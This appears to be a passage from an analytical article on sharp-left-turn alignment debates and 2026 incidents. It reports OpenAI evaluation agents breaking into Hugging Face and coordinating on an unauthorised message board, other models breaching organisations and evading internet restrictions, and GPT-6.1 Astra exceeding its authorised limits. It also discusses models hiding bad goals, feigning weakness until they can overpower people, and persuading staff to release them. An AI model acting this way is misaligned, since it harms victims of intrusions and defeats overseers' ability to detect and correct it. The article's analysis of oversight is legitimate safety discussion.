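Jermyn suggests two ways to avoid the middle. Researchers can put weak models in situations that make alignment more likely to fail, so that they see the failure early. They can also focus alignment work on the most advanced kind of AI at the time, rather than on very different designs, in the hope of delaying a turn until AI can help more.

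A commenter objected that people could safely test even human-level AI inside a simulation, if they gave it no knowledge of laboratories or the internet. Jermyn doubted that companies would do this, since they were already training models on enormous amounts of internet text. His best guess was that containment would fail because a model persuaded someone at the laboratory to let it go online.

### Aligning the system before it changes

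In its second post, the DeepMind team considers which alignment techniques could still help if a turn did happen. The team's most promising plan, like Ruthenis's, is to find a model with good goals beforehand and rely on it to protect those goals. Techniques for inspecting a model's reasoning, or finding out what it really believes, would then have to work only before the turn.

A model that learns it is in training while it still has bad goals has a reason to hide them. The team would therefore train a model to understand its situation only once it had good goals. They would start again whenever they found signs of deception or bad goals, or whenever a leap in ability was approaching and the model wasn't aligned.

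The team worries that badly aligned models may greatly outnumber good ones. Suppose only one model in 100 has good goals, and the inspection passes that model but also 5 per cent of the other 99. About five bad models will pass for every good one, so a model that passes has only about a 17 per cent chance of being good. Repeating the search with the same inspection wouldn't improve those odds, and a company under commercial pressure might not be willing to start again even once.

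The second half of the plan requires the model to foresee how it might change. The team thinks this may be easier than general planning, because many people who plan badly can still predict that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers, and stay at home. A model with that much foresight might avoid new ways of thinking that would alter its goals. But if it gains this foresight only during the turn, it will be too late to avoid them.

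One commenter thought the plan missed the main danger, the problem Ruthenis calls goal translation. Krakovna agreed that it was serious. She hoped that a helpful model would ask people what they wanted whenever its understanding of the world changed, but acknowledged that a lot depends on its initial goals.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 tested how quickly people notice an AI doing something it shouldn't. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their computer security skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were likely responsible and moved to contain them.

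OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it to its own agents, four days after the victim had gone public. That would be quick for many computer crime investigations, but 1,200 agents running nonstop for nine days would put in about 260,000 hours, or roughly 130 years of full-time work by one person.

In a brief independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

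The agents' behavior looks like specification gaming on a large scale. It wasn't a sharp left turn in Soares's sense, because the agents used the kind of skill OpenAI was testing and there is no sign that their abilities had suddenly spread to new fields. But the incident shows that a developer can lose track of what its agents are doing for more than a week, even in an evaluation it set up itself.

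Anthropic had a similar problem. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Some of the breaches dated back to April, so the public learned of them months later, regardless of when Anthropic itself found out.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI acted once it knew. On 7 August, according to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped some of its training of new models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September.

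Despite the stronger controls, on 20 September an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press links the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

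On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is the clearest case of the system working as people would hope, because testers found the fault before the public had the model and the company gave up the planned release.

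A pause only gives people time to find a solution. By early October, OpenAI hadn't announced that it had fixed the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, and its competitors hadn't stopped. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Anthropic had paused some riskier training for several weeks over the summer. But in February, according to Semafor, it had dropped a pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If the first company to notice a problem stops and the others continue, the problem may appear next in a competitor's model.

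### Caught in time, or still weak enough to catch?

An optimist can say that 2026 went roughly as Christiano would expect. AI systems misbehaved while they were still controllable, their developers found out, outsiders investigated, and OpenAI lost time and probably money by stopping. A gradual turn should produce early failures like these, and companies did not ignore them, at least this time.

A pessimist can reply that people caught these systems because the systems weren't good enough at avoiding it. The Hugging Face agents attacked a company that could detect the intrusion, and left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. A more capable AI might pretend to be less intelligent than it is and wait until it could overpower people, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests. People can't tell from the failures they have caught how many systems have avoided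 detection.

The optimist seems right about how companies behave, which was uncertain before 2026. But the pessimist also seems right that we can learn little from this about an AI that understands how its supervisors detect misbehaviour.

How quickly each incident is discovered, and by whom, would be better evidence than the number of incidents. If developers find problems sooner as their models become more capable, and find them before the victims do, supervision is improving at least as fast as the models' ability to evade it. OpenAI took nine days to trace the July attack, but by 25 September, five days after the September incident, it had stopped the run and reported what happened. That is an improvement, but the September incident involved one agent in a run that OpenAI was already supervising, while the July attack involved about 700 agents and a company outside its control.
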